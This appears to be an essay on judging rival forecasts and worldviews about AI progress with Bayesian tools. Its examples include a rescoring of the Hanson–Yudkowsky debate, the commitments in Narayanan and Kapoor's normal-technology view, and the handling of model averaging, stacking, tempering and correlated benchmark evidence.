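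Without a record of their predictions, both sides of an argument can believe that events proved them right. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s, conservative American experts believed the Soviet system would not change, while liberal ones feared that President Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither group expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. The conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the change. If both groups had considered the reforms about equally unlikely, the reforms should hardly have changed the odds between their views.

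Reconstructing the likelihood before looking up the answer helps protect against hindsight. *Predicting The Past* (2025) proposes this for historians. Where records are missing, they would write down their assumptions and predict what happened, and later discoveries or declassified documents would test the predictions. The same method could work for obscure questions about AI, such as a company's unpublished spending in a past year. It is much harder to use for famous events, because almost anyone qualified to interpret an old text about AI also knows how the technology developed.

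### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, scored 15 years later

The most detailed reconstruction for AI concerns a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could improve itself to become far more intelligent than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected fast growth, but spread across a whole economy of machines and their owners. In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger went through about 700 pages of their posts, essays and a live debate, looking for predictions that could now be judged on strong evidence. Using a single collection made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst predictions.

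The reviewer judged each prediction by asking who would have been more surprised by the outcome, someone who accepted Hanson's view or someone who accepted Yudkowsky's. This is a Bayes factor without the numbers, so it shows which view the evidence favors but only roughly how strongly.

| Question | Yudkowsky's position | Hanson's position | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts and rules entered by hand | Almost no chance of working | Promising, and serious AI projects would probably import its knowledge | Clearly Yudkowsky |
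| Brain emulations, scanned human brains running on computers | AI designed by people will probably come first | Emulations are slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, but a small change |
| Exchange of learned content between AIs | Very difficult, even between AIs of the same design | Fairly easy once designs become standard | Clearly Hanson |
| Sharing of improvements between AIs | Improvements will mostly stay with one AI | Improvements will spread | Clearly Hanson |
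| Algorithms against computation | Algorithms matter much more, and a 2008 desktop could probably run a mind of human level | Hardware and accumulated knowledge matter more than new designs | Hanson |

The result on brain emulations led to only a small update because both men had been very unsure about dates. On the exchange of content, the reviewer argued that most of the field had settled on one design, the transformer, and that engineers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. On computation, the reviewer pointed out that the amount used in training had doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that better performance nearly always required this growth.

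The reviewer thought Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but that different weights could support anything from a tie to a large lead in his favor.

Several readers replied that the review had misread one of the two men. One thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, because he expected each skill to need custom engineering, and that this was why he admired Cyc. On that reading, the success of general-purpose networks is a large miss for Hanson that the table leaves out. Others would have scored the question of whether AI systems exchange content in Yudkowsky's favor, since developers mostly train new systems from scratch. They doubted that two language models could learn from each other except by training on each other's outputs. Another reader cited research on merging language models by averaging their weights, but the doubters answered that this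 requires models with a common starting point.

The readers who defended Yudkowsky on computation distinguished running a mind from training one. His desktop estimate was about running one, and by 2023 people could run small language models on a laptop. The reviewer replied that these were much weaker than the best models, and that Yudkowsky had meant a mind that could learn. One reader suggested that researchers in 2008 might have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. This may be true, but the surprise test is about what someone with Yudkowsky's view would have expected to happen, not what could have happened.

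Hindsight affected the two debaters as well. Yudkowsky later said that he had argued in the debate for simple designs that work across many subjects, and that GPT-3 had proved him more right than he expected. The reviewer searched the text for this argument but could not find it. The closest passages claimed that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, which concerns breadth rather than simplicity. The reviewer classed this question as unclear, along with the question of how much AI would depend on human knowledge. On the latter, Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Hanson's was GPT-4, which learned from a large part of everything people have written.

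An example with invented numbers shows how much the overall result depends on a single reading. If a clear verdict and the verdict on computation each count as a factor of 3, and a small verdict counts as 1.5, Hanson's three wins multiply to 27 and Yudkowsky's two to 4.5, so the record favors Hanson by a factor of 6. The reviewer said that the two questions about sharing mirror each other, and counting them as one reduces that factor to 2. If the two stay separate but the critics are right about the exchange of content, its factor of 3 goes to Yudkowsky, and the record favors him by a factor of 1.5.

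The verdict on Cyc is the most secure of the five because both men had been explicit and Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. Where careful readers disagree about what a passage implied, the likelihood should reflect their disagreement. If one reading makes the outcome 80 percent likely, another makes it 20 percent likely, and both seem equally good, the scorer should use 50 percent. Averaging the readings this way usually brings the factor closer to 1.

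### When holders dispute what their view predicts

Living authors can correct a misreading, but they can also describe their view so broadly that hardly anything would count against it. When Narayanan and Kapoor rejected GPT-5's disappointing launch as support for their view, they were defending the claim that many of the limits on AI's power are caused by things outside the systems themselves, so better technical design can't remove them. They say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. A weak new model is about as likely whether or not this claim is true, so the factor for the claim is about 1.

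They also call this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological. Evidence that distinguishes the two sides can't make a claim they both accept more probable. If that description is right, the normal-technology view would lose little probability from most failed predictions and gain little from successful ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more definite in their November 2025 joint statement with the *AI 2027* side. There, Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of the statement. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They grant that their thesis is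 more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates the research that improves AI.

These commitments do allow a calculation. The *AI 2027* side thought strong AGI more likely than not within the decade. Suppose they would say 60 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor 5 percent. If strong AGI arrives in that time, the odds shift by a factor of 12 against the normal-technology view. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, in the view's favor.

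GPT-5's launch could therefore have given the view some support. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disappointing model in 2025 was 30 percent likely in a world heading for strong AGI by 2035 and 45 percent likely in a world that was not. The launch was then 1.5 times as likely in the second world, which is the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their objection is correct for the causal claim, but a reader could reasonably have become slightly more confident in their forecast about strong AGI. The two claims need separate likelihoods, and strong later models would count against the forecast in the same way.

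Kapoor and colleagues' test for failure still has a gap. They add that the normal-technology framework might remain useful if strong AGI came more gradually, but they don't say how gradually. If very capable systems spread through the economy over eight years, one side could call that gradual and the other could call it the failure the statement described. Before scoring that outcome, the two camps would need to agree on a measure, such as the share of existing jobs that AI can do at a given date.

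## Views that come in several versions, and views that are all false

Most broad views about AI come in several versions. For example, people who believe scaling is sufficient for human-level AI may expect it in 2028 or in 2045. A record of resolved questions can have a different probability under each version, so calculating the likelihood of the view as a whole requires specifying how probable each version was before the questions were resolved.

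The versions also have to exclude one another. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis adds a claim to the weak form, so the two versions to score are the weak form with that claim false and the weak form with it true.

### One record, two updates

The marginal likelihood of a view is its likelihood averaged over its versions, weighted by how probable each version was before the record came in:

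marginal likelihood of A = sum over A's versions of (weight of the version within A × likelihood of the record under that version)

Suppose view A has a fast and a slow version, equally probable at the start, and its rival B has only one version. Someone begins with even odds between A and B. (The figures are invented.)

| | Credence before | Likelihood of the record | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
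| A, fast version | 25% | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 5.6% |
| A, slow version | 25% | 0.009 | 0.00225 | 50.0% |
| B | 50% | 0.004 | 0.00200 | 44.4% |

A's marginal likelihood is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.005. The Bayes factor for A over B is 0.005 ÷ 0.004 = 1.25, so credence in A rises from 50 to 56 percent. Within A, the fast version's share falls from 50 to 10 percent. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, distinguishes these two levels of inference, comparing the models with one another and fitting each model to the data.

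The two updates can go in opposite directions. If the public knows A mainly through its fast version, A's supporters could truthfully say that the record had favored their view, even though the fast version had become less than a quarter as probable as before.

A common mistake is to compare B with whichever version of A did best, here the slow one, as if A's holders had been committed to it all along. That gives a factor of 0.009 ÷ 0.004 = 2.25 and a credence in A of 69 percent.

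Another mistake is to keep the starting weights for every question. Suppose A starts with equal weight on its fast and slow versions, and each of two questions has a 90 percent chance of a yes under the fast version and a 10 percent chance under the slow version. A's probability for the first yes is 0.5. After that yes, the fast version has 90 percent of A's weight, so A's probability for a second yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The marginal likelihood of both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Keeping the starting weights would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is too low because the answers are independent only within each version. Under A as a whole, they both depend on which version is true.

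### Why allowing everything is costly

Suppose holders of a flexible view think a milestone could come in any of ten years, and give each year 10 percent. Holders of a rival view give 30 percent to each of the first two years and 5 percent to each of the other eight. If the milestone arrives in the first year, the result favors the rival view by a factor of 3. The flexible view allowed for that result, but it allowed for every other year just as much. If the milestone arrives in the eighth year, the result favors the flexible view by a factor of 2.

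This is the Bayesian form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A view's probabilities for all possible records must add up to 1, so a view that can accommodate many records assigns less probability to each. MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory has the rule "add a whole number", where that number and the starting value can each be anything from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, so the theory assigns it a probability of about 0.0001. A second theory uses a cubic formula with three adjustable fractions. One setting of those fractions also fits all four numbers, but so many other settings were possible that the marginal likelihood is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data therefore favor the first theory by about forty million to one, even without a prior preference for simpler theories.

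MacKay writes the marginal likelihood approximately as

marginal likelihood ≈ likelihood under the best version × Occam factor

where the Occam factor is the share of the view's versions, by prior weight, that survive the data. If a view has ten equally weighted versions and the record rules out nine of them, the factor is about one tenth. In the example of A and B it is 0.005 ÷ 0.009, or 0.56, because the fast version survives only slightly.

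A's marginal likelihood can't fall below half the slow version's likelihood, because that version had half the weight. So however long the record becomes, keeping the fast version open lowers A's marginal likelihood by at most a factor of 2, or 3 decibans, compared with having committed to the slow one. The reduction also depends on how much the versions' predictions differ. If a view has fifty versions that imply the same probabilities for every question, its marginal likelihood is the same as it would be with only one of them.

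### How much the weights matter

A's result depends on giving its fast and slow versions equal weight. If A's holders had given the fast version 80 percent, the marginal likelihood would have been 0.0026 and credence in A would have fallen to 39 percent. If they had given the slow version 80 percent, credence in A would have risen to 65 percent. The record favors A only if the fast version had less than 62.5 percent of A's weight.

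Unlike the starting odds between views, these weights affect the Bayes factor itself, so two people can agree on every version's forecasts and still disagree about which view the record favors. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they compare models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with one unknown quantity that the data place between −1 and 1. A prior bell curve of width 10 centered on zero hardly restricts the quantity, so widening the curve to 100 or 1,000 would make almost no difference to the estimate, but it would divide the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

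If nobody wrote down such weights in advance, a scorer can at least report the range of results. Depending on the weights, credence in A after this record could be anywhere from 20 to 69 percent, so we can't tell from the record alone whether it rose.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi 2022) shows that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with how well a model predicts new data. The paper's partial remedy is a conditional marginal likelihood, which uses the early data only to adjust the weights and scores the model on the rest. For a worldview, that would mean using the first few questions to adjust the weights on the fast and slow versions, then comparing A with B on the later questions. This makes the original weights matter less, but it also removes the penalty for A's early vagueness. The method is reasonable for deciding whose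 forecasts to use next year, but less suitable for deciding which view deserved belief from the start.

### The unlisted alternative

So far we have assumed that either A or B is true. Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints an objection that the statistician George Barnard made to L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962. Probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard thought nobody could ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

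The usual repair is to add one more hypothesis, "none of the above". Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with its name, the catch-all. In principle it has a marginal likelihood like any other view, but most of its versions are ideas that nobody has had yet, so nobody can state their forecasts or weights. Salmon says in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990) that estimating this likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science. Some undiscovered theory would probably have made the evidence certain, but we can't infer from that the average likelihood over all the undiscovered theories.

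The problem remains even if a forecaster compares a thesis with its denial. In the olympiad example, the imagined forecaster judged a gold medal 10 percent likely if scaling sufficiency was false. That figure had to cover every way the thesis could be false, including ways the forecaster had never considered.

Suppose someone gives the catch-all 10 percent and divides the rest equally between A and B. The two listed views then contribute 0.45 × 0.005 + 0.45 × 0.004 = 0.00405 to the total probability of the record. The catch-all contributes 0.1 times an unknown likelihood between 0 and 1, so its credence after the record could be anything from zero to 96 percent. If the average probability of the record under the unlisted views were 0.01, the catch-all's credence would be 20 percent.

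Salmon's solution is to calculate only the odds between listed theories. The total probability of the evidence, which includes the catch-all, appears in the formula for both A and B, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The odds of 5 to 4 between A and B therefore don't depend on the catch-all's likelihood, but the 56 percent does, unless it means "56 percent if one of the two is true".

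Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, build this into a formal system that leaves the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknowns. In their example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. That result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second, so the odds move towards "careless" by a factor of 3.2 million. But 0.00032 is still very low, which leads her to think of a third hypothesis, that the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. She takes its prior probability from the catch-all, so the odds between the first two hypotheses don't change. If she gives contamination a prior of only 1 percent and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its probability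 after the tests is 98 percent.

The odds between the listed views can be correct even when the evidence shows that all of them are probably false. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, work out when this happens. In their example there are 26 theories about what an urn contains, each half as probable as the one before. The first 25 each give a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of drawing a ball marked Z, and the last, with a prior of about 1.5 in 100 million, implies that every ball is marked Z. If someone draws a Z, an analyst who had left out the three least probable theories as negligible would keep the first at 50 percent, when its correct probability is now below one in a million. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that people can safely ignore unlisted theories only if they are certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if at least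 one listed theory made the evidence reasonably likely.

The second condition needs care with a long record, because any particular set of answers to dozens of uncertain questions is improbable even under a true view. A better test is whether a view did much worse than its own holders should have expected. If A's probabilities in the earlier six-question table had been exactly right, its expected log score would have been −13.2 decibans, with a standard deviation of 5.3. It scored −20.4, about 1.3 standard deviations lower. B fell short by less than one standard deviation, and neither result is alarming. If every listed view had fallen short by three or four standard deviations, that would be a strong reason to look for a new view before arguing about the odds between the old ones.

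Both sides of a dispute can be wrong for a long time without noticing. Salmon describes the early nineteenth-century dispute over whether light was a wave or a stream of particles. David Brewster found that some gases block light of one precise color while letting almost identical colors through, and neither theory could make this result likely. Salmon says that, in hindsight, the catch-all hypothesis that neither theory was right looked very plausible. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky may be a similar case, since neither man clearly described a world in which the leading systems would be general-purpose networks trained on human writing.

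### Near certainty in the least bad view

Forecasters who don't want to choose between views can blend the views' forecasts, as people with divided credence do. Bayesian model averaging weights each view in the blend by its credence after the record:

weight of view k = (prior of k × marginal likelihood of k) ÷ (sum of the same product over all listed views)

The weights are the right credences if one of the listed views is true. Yao and colleagues explain that if none is, the weights eventually settle on the single view closest to the truth, meaning the one with the best expected log score. In their example, the data come from a bell curve centered on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are centered on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, averaging puts all the weight on the model centered on 3, although a blend of the models centered on 3 and 4 would predict better.

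Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, examine what happens when two views are equally wrong. A coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the second model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Twelve more heads than tails makes someone 99 percent certain of the second model, and a gap that large in either direction is normal in a long series of fair tosses. The chance of becoming more than 99 percent certain of one of the two false models is about 27 percent after 100 tosses, 73 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after a million.

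If one model is slightly less wrong than the other, the method eventually favors that model, but it "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", in Yang and Zhu's words. If a coin is fair and the two models put the chance of heads at 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the method still has a 15 percent chance of giving the second a probability above 99 percent. This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. If they put the chance at 0.4 and 0.42, the method comes to favor the better model without such reversals. Rival worldviews about AI often err in opposite directions, one expecting too much and the other too little.

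*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern outside such constructed examples, in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience. Nearly all the probability went to one model, even though the models did not differ greatly on other measures of fit. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a larger sample reduces the influence of the prior but generally can't reduce the effect of a wrong model.

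With only six questions, this danger is minor. But if the pattern of answers in the earlier table repeated ten times, giving 60 independent questions, the Bayes factor of 7/9 would become (7/9)¹⁰, or 0.08, and credence in A would fall from 50 to 7.5 percent. That would be correct if either A or B had to be true, but if both were false, it would mean only that B fit the answers better than A did.

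### Stacking: which mixture predicts best

Stacking drops the question of which view is true and looks for the mixture that would have predicted best. Yao and colleagues choose weights w that are not negative, add up to 1 and maximize

average over questions i of log( sum over views k of w_k × p_k(answer i) )

Here p_k(answer i) is the probability that view k gives to the actual answer to question i. If a view has adjustable parts, they are first fitted to all the other answers, so that the view can't score well just because it was fitted to the answer it is predicting. Views whose forecasts were recorded beforehand don't need this step.

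Model averaging multiplies each view's probabilities over the whole record and then compares the products, so small differences accumulate until one view has nearly all the weight. Stacking instead mixes the views' probabilities on each question separately. If the coin lands heads 520 times out of 1,000, model averaging favors the 0.6 model over the 0.4 model by 11 million to one. Stacking gives the 0.6 model a weight of 60 percent and the 0.4 model 40 percent, for a forecast of 0.52.

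On the six-question record, stacking gives A a weight of 48 percent. The mixture would have scored −17.8 decibans, better than either view alone, because each view did well on questions where the other did badly. If the same pattern repeated ten times, the weight would still be 48 percent, but model averaging would give A a credence of 7.5 percent. A forecaster who wanted good predictions would then do well to keep giving A almost half the weight.

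Stacking weights are each model's share of the combined forecast, not its probability of being true. The two coin models get weights of 60 and 40 percent even though both are false, and a view that closely duplicates another may get no weight even if it is just as plausible. In the bell-curve example, adding a second copy of the model centered on 4 doubles that model's weight under model averaging but leaves the stacked forecast unchanged. Someone who gives equal priors to three similar fast-progress scenarios and one slow one has in effect given fast progress a prior of 75 percent, and stacking avoids that.

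Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable in small samples. Without question 5, the one on which A was confidently wrong, A's stacking weight would rise from 48 to 100 percent, while its credence under model averaging would rise from 44 to 78 percent. The score of −17.8 also overstates stacking's performance, because the weights were chosen after the answers were known. Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the separate models with a larger one that contains them all as special cases. For worldviews, this means writing down the intermediate view, as someone who noticed that the coin models erred in opposite directions might propose 0.5.

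### Down-weighting the likelihood

The other remedy keeps credences but makes them move less. In a tempered likelihood, an exponent η (eta) between 0 and 1 reduces the effect of the evidence:

new credence in a version ∝ old credence × (likelihood of the record under that version)^η

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the evidence has no effect. For two views with one version each, the exponent η multiplies the weight of evidence, so with η = 0.5 a factor of 100 (20 decibans) counts as a factor of 10 (10 decibans).

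Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show why raising the likelihood to a power below 1 can help. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to data whose true average was a flat line. Every model assumed the same amount of random scatter everywhere, but about half the points lay exactly on the line and the rest were scattered around it. The flat line was among the models and was the best of them. Standard Bayesian updating nevertheless moved towards more complicated curves as the data grew, and it predicted poorly. An exponent of about 0.4 corrected this in one case with 100 data points.

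They choose the exponent with a method called SafeBayes, which goes through the data in order and picks the η that minimizes

sum over i of [ average over versions of −log p(answer i under that version) ]

where the average uses the tempered credences from the earlier answers. The ordinary log score would average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm. That rewards a mixture for predicting well even if no single version in it does, which is how the trouble arises. SafeBayes measures how well a version drawn at random would predict, so it chooses a low η when the credences are spread over versions that disagree.

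Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard updating is fine for anyone who cares only about the log score. Tempering is for people who want something else from the model, such as a good estimate of the average. For worldviews, this means tempering is useful for finding which version of a view is nearest the truth, but adds little if the goal is only the best-scoring blend of forecasts.

The exponent applies to each version's likelihood, not to the view's marginal likelihood, and the choice can change the result. With η = 0.5, the two versions of A in the first example have tempered likelihoods of 0.032 and 0.095, which average 0.063, the same as B's. Credence in A therefore stays at 50 percent instead of rising to 56, and the fast version falls only to 12.5 percent. Applying the exponent to A's marginal likelihood would have given a credence in A of 53 percent.

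Tempering slows the move to near certainty but doesn't stop it. In the coin example, η = 0.5 reduces the chance of being 99 percent sure of a false model after 1,000 tosses from 73 to about 47 percent, but that chance still approaches 100 percent with enough tosses. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a different update that stays spread over several versions when no single version fits, and criticizes the standard and tempered methods for not accounting for this misfit.

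Jewson lists several ways to set the exponent, and most of them need many observations of the same kind. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result suggesting that the choice may hardly affect predictions when there is a great deal of data. With a record of only a few dozen questions about AI, the choice probably matters, but there is probably too little data to learn the exponent. Anyone who tempers such a record should therefore fix the exponent in advance and use the same one for every view.

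## When several questions share one cause

Ten benchmark questions may provide little more evidence than two if all ten answers depend on how capable the year's best model turns out to be. Multiplying their ten Bayes factors then counts that one fact ten times. The product rule avoids this by using the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, but deciding which questions depend on one another, and how strongly, is difficult.

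### Dependence given a view

Two answers are independent given a view if someone certain of that view would learn nothing about the second answer from the first. Multiplying separate factors for the two answers is valid only if the answers are independent given each view.

Questions on different topics can fail this test. In an example from Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, climate change makes a warm year more likely in both the Canadian Prairies and Eastern Europe. But El Niño can also warm both regions in the same year, so even someone certain about climate change would learn something about one region's temperature from the other's. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* points out that forecasts of OpenAI's revenue and of when its shares will start trading may rest on the same assumptions. Questions on the same topic can also be independent. For example, whether a model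 reaches a given score on a mathematics test may have little to do with whether a mathematics contest admits AI entrants.

The answers will also be correlated for someone who is undecided between the views, but this isn't a problem either. Suppose two questions each have an 80 percent chance of a yes under A and 20 percent under B, the answers are independent under each view, and someone starts with even odds. A yes on the first question raises their probability of a yes on the second from 50 to 68 percent, but only because it has made them more confident in A. Two yeses still multiply the odds on A by 4 × 4 = 16.

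Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, criticize philosophers who treat evidence as independent whenever it comes from different materials or methods. In their example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, compared with 40 percent for each among the others. Each clue alone therefore favors a killer from La Jolla by a factor of 1.5. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others, so together the clues favor a killer from elsewhere by a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate factors would have given 2.25 in favor of La Jolla.

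They also describe a real case in which different methods shared a flaw. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using several kinds of microscopy saw what looked like a new structure inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that sample preparation had created it. *General capability* raises a similar doubt about two measures of AI progress, one based on benchmark scores and the other on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Both sped up in 2024, but a shared measurement problem may explain this, in which case neither confirms the other. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is almost certainly true.

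### The six questions again

With independent answers, the six-question record gave a Bayes factor of 7/9 and a credence in A of 44 percent. A partial overlap between questions 2 and 3 lowered that credence to 31 percent. Now suppose that after a yes on question 2, a yes on question 3 has a 70 percent chance under both views. Question 3 then no longer distinguishes between the views, so its factor of 7/3 drops out. The Bayes factor for the record falls to 1/3, and the credence in A falls to 25 percent.

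Now suppose that questions 2 and 3 are independent, but that question 5 asks whether a model will reach a certain score on a test by a certain date, and question 6 asks the same about a higher score. A no on question 5 guarantees a no on question 6 under both views, so question 6's factor changes from 1/2 to 1. This raises the factor for the record to 14/9 and the credence in A to 61 percent.

Allowing for dependence can therefore reverse an update as well as shrink it, depending on whether the repeated evidence was for A or against it. Tempering the whole record can't reverse the update, because 7/9 raised to any positive power is still below 1. If both pairs of questions overlap, the factor is 2/3 and the credence in A is 40 percent. A's supporters have a motive to notice only the overlap between questions 5 and 6, and B's supporters only the one between questions 2 and 3, so a scorer should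 look for overlaps among both the hits and the misses.

### Averaging over a shared cause

With more questions, stating every conditional probability becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a full description takes 1,023 separate probabilities for each view. A simpler method is to name the shared cause, list its possible states, and treat the answers as independent within each state:

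likelihood of the record under V = sum over states c of P(c given V) × P(E₁ given c and V) × … × P(Eₙ given c and V)

This is the same calculation as the average over a view's versions, but here the states are things that might happen if the view is true. With two states and ten questions, it needs only 21 probabilities for each view.

Suppose a year can be strong or weak for AI capability, and a strong year has an 80 percent chance under view A and a 40 percent chance under view B. Under both views, each of ten benchmark questions has a 90 percent chance of a yes in a strong year and a 30 percent chance in a weak one. (These figures are invented.) A single question then has a 78 percent chance of a yes under A and a 54 percent chance under B, so a yes favors A by a factor of 1.44.

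After the first yes, people who hold view A should put the chance of a strong year at 92 percent, and people who hold view B should put it at 67 percent. Their probabilities for a second yes are therefore 85 and 70 percent, so a second yes favors A by a factor of only 1.22. The factor falls to 1.09 for the third yes and 1.03 for the fourth.

| Answers to the ten questions | Factor for A over B, multiplying separate factors | Factor for A over B, averaging over the shared cause |
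|---|---|---|
| 10 yes | 40 | 2.0 |
| 7 yes, 3 no | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 no | 0.0006 | 0.33 |

Ten yeses favor A slightly less than two independent yeses would, since two would favor it by a factor of 1.44² ≈ 2.1. From the ten answers we can learn at most whether the year was strong or weak, and a strong year is only twice as likely under A as under B. A weak year is three times as likely under B as under A, so ten noes can't count against A by more than a factor of 3.

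The record of seven yeses and three noes is stronger evidence for A once the scorer allows for the shared cause. It is about six times as likely in a strong year as in a weak one, so it shows fairly clearly that the year was strong. A scorer who multiplies separate factors misses this and counts each no heavily against A. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that researchers have been wrong to equate dependence with redundancy, because dependence can also make evidence more informative.

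The form of the dependence matters too. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, consider two doctors who agree on a diagnosis, perhaps because they used the same test results, had similar training, or talked to each other. Each explanation requires a different model. Two AI questions that resolve from the same leaderboard are like the doctors who used the same test results, because an error in the leaderboard could make both answers wrong.

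### The effective number of questions

A common shortcut replaces the number of observations with a smaller effective number. Take n observations that each have variance σ², where every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of k independent observations has variance σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives

effective number k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

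Ten observations count as ten if they are uncorrelated, two if r is 0.44, and one if they are perfectly correlated. As n grows, k approaches 1 ÷ r, so if the correlation is 0.5, even a thousand questions count as fewer than two independent ones. The 2022 tournament's four AI results probably amount to fewer than four separate tests because they all concerned test or olympiad scores.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established this kind of equivalence for sources whose estimates have correlated errors, especially normally distributed ones. They found that the information added by each further dependent source can shrink rapidly. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, describes similar results for dependent experts and notes that in some cases one can find only upper and lower limits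 for the equivalent number of independent experts.

The formula is exact for the variance of an average when all the variances and correlations are equal, but it is only a rough guide for Bayes factors on yes-or-no questions. In the example of strong and weak years, the correlation between two answers is about 0.34 under either view, so ten questions should count as about 2.5. Keeping a quarter of the total weight of evidence would reduce the factor of 40 for ten yeses to 2.5, fairly close to the correct 2.0. But it would also reduce the factor of 1.4 for seven yeses and three noes to 1.1, when the correct figure is 1.7. The formula also can't reproduce the reversals in the six-question record, because it shrinks all the evidence by the same proportion. It is most useful as a warning before anyone has worked out a proper model.

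### How much AI benchmarks have in common

Several analyses have looked for a general capability factor, a single quantity that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores on AI benchmarks. Most use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, or the related method of factor analysis.

Estimates of how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single factor explains range from about half to 90 percent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the first component explained about half. A much smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)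 found that one factor explained 75 percent across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 percent across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (models at particular settings). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent across five benchmarks, but had complete scores for only 19 models.

Krakauer also gives a formula for the number of dimensions that a set of benchmarks measures:

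effective dimensionality = (sum of the components' variances)² ÷ (sum of their squares)

On his figures, the five benchmarks have an effective dimensionality of about 1.2. He argues that the general factor has since weakened. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a change.

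These percentages probably overstate the dependence that matters for judging worldviews. A model from 2026 beats one from 2020 on almost any benchmark, so comparing models of very different ages produces high correlations. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different ones. Most views about AI already predict that newer models will do better, so two benchmarks are dependent in the relevant sense only if a result better or worse than a view predicted on one makes a similar miss on the other more likely.

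Zhu comes closer to answering this by removing the trend with release date, which lowers the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for this drop includes zero, but the remaining share suggests that release date doesn't fully explain the dependence between benchmarks. The share doesn't give a value of r for the formula. If r given a view were 0.2, ten benchmark questions would count as 3.6, and if it were 0.79, Zhu's average rank correlation, they would count as 1.2.

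One number still doesn't describe a model fully. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single capability scale, finds that the scale predicts benchmark scores well but acknowledges that two models can swap places from one field to another. Zhu tested how well scores on other benchmarks predict scores on those meant to imitate paid work. A simple average explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. (The improvement appeared with the linear methods that fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.)

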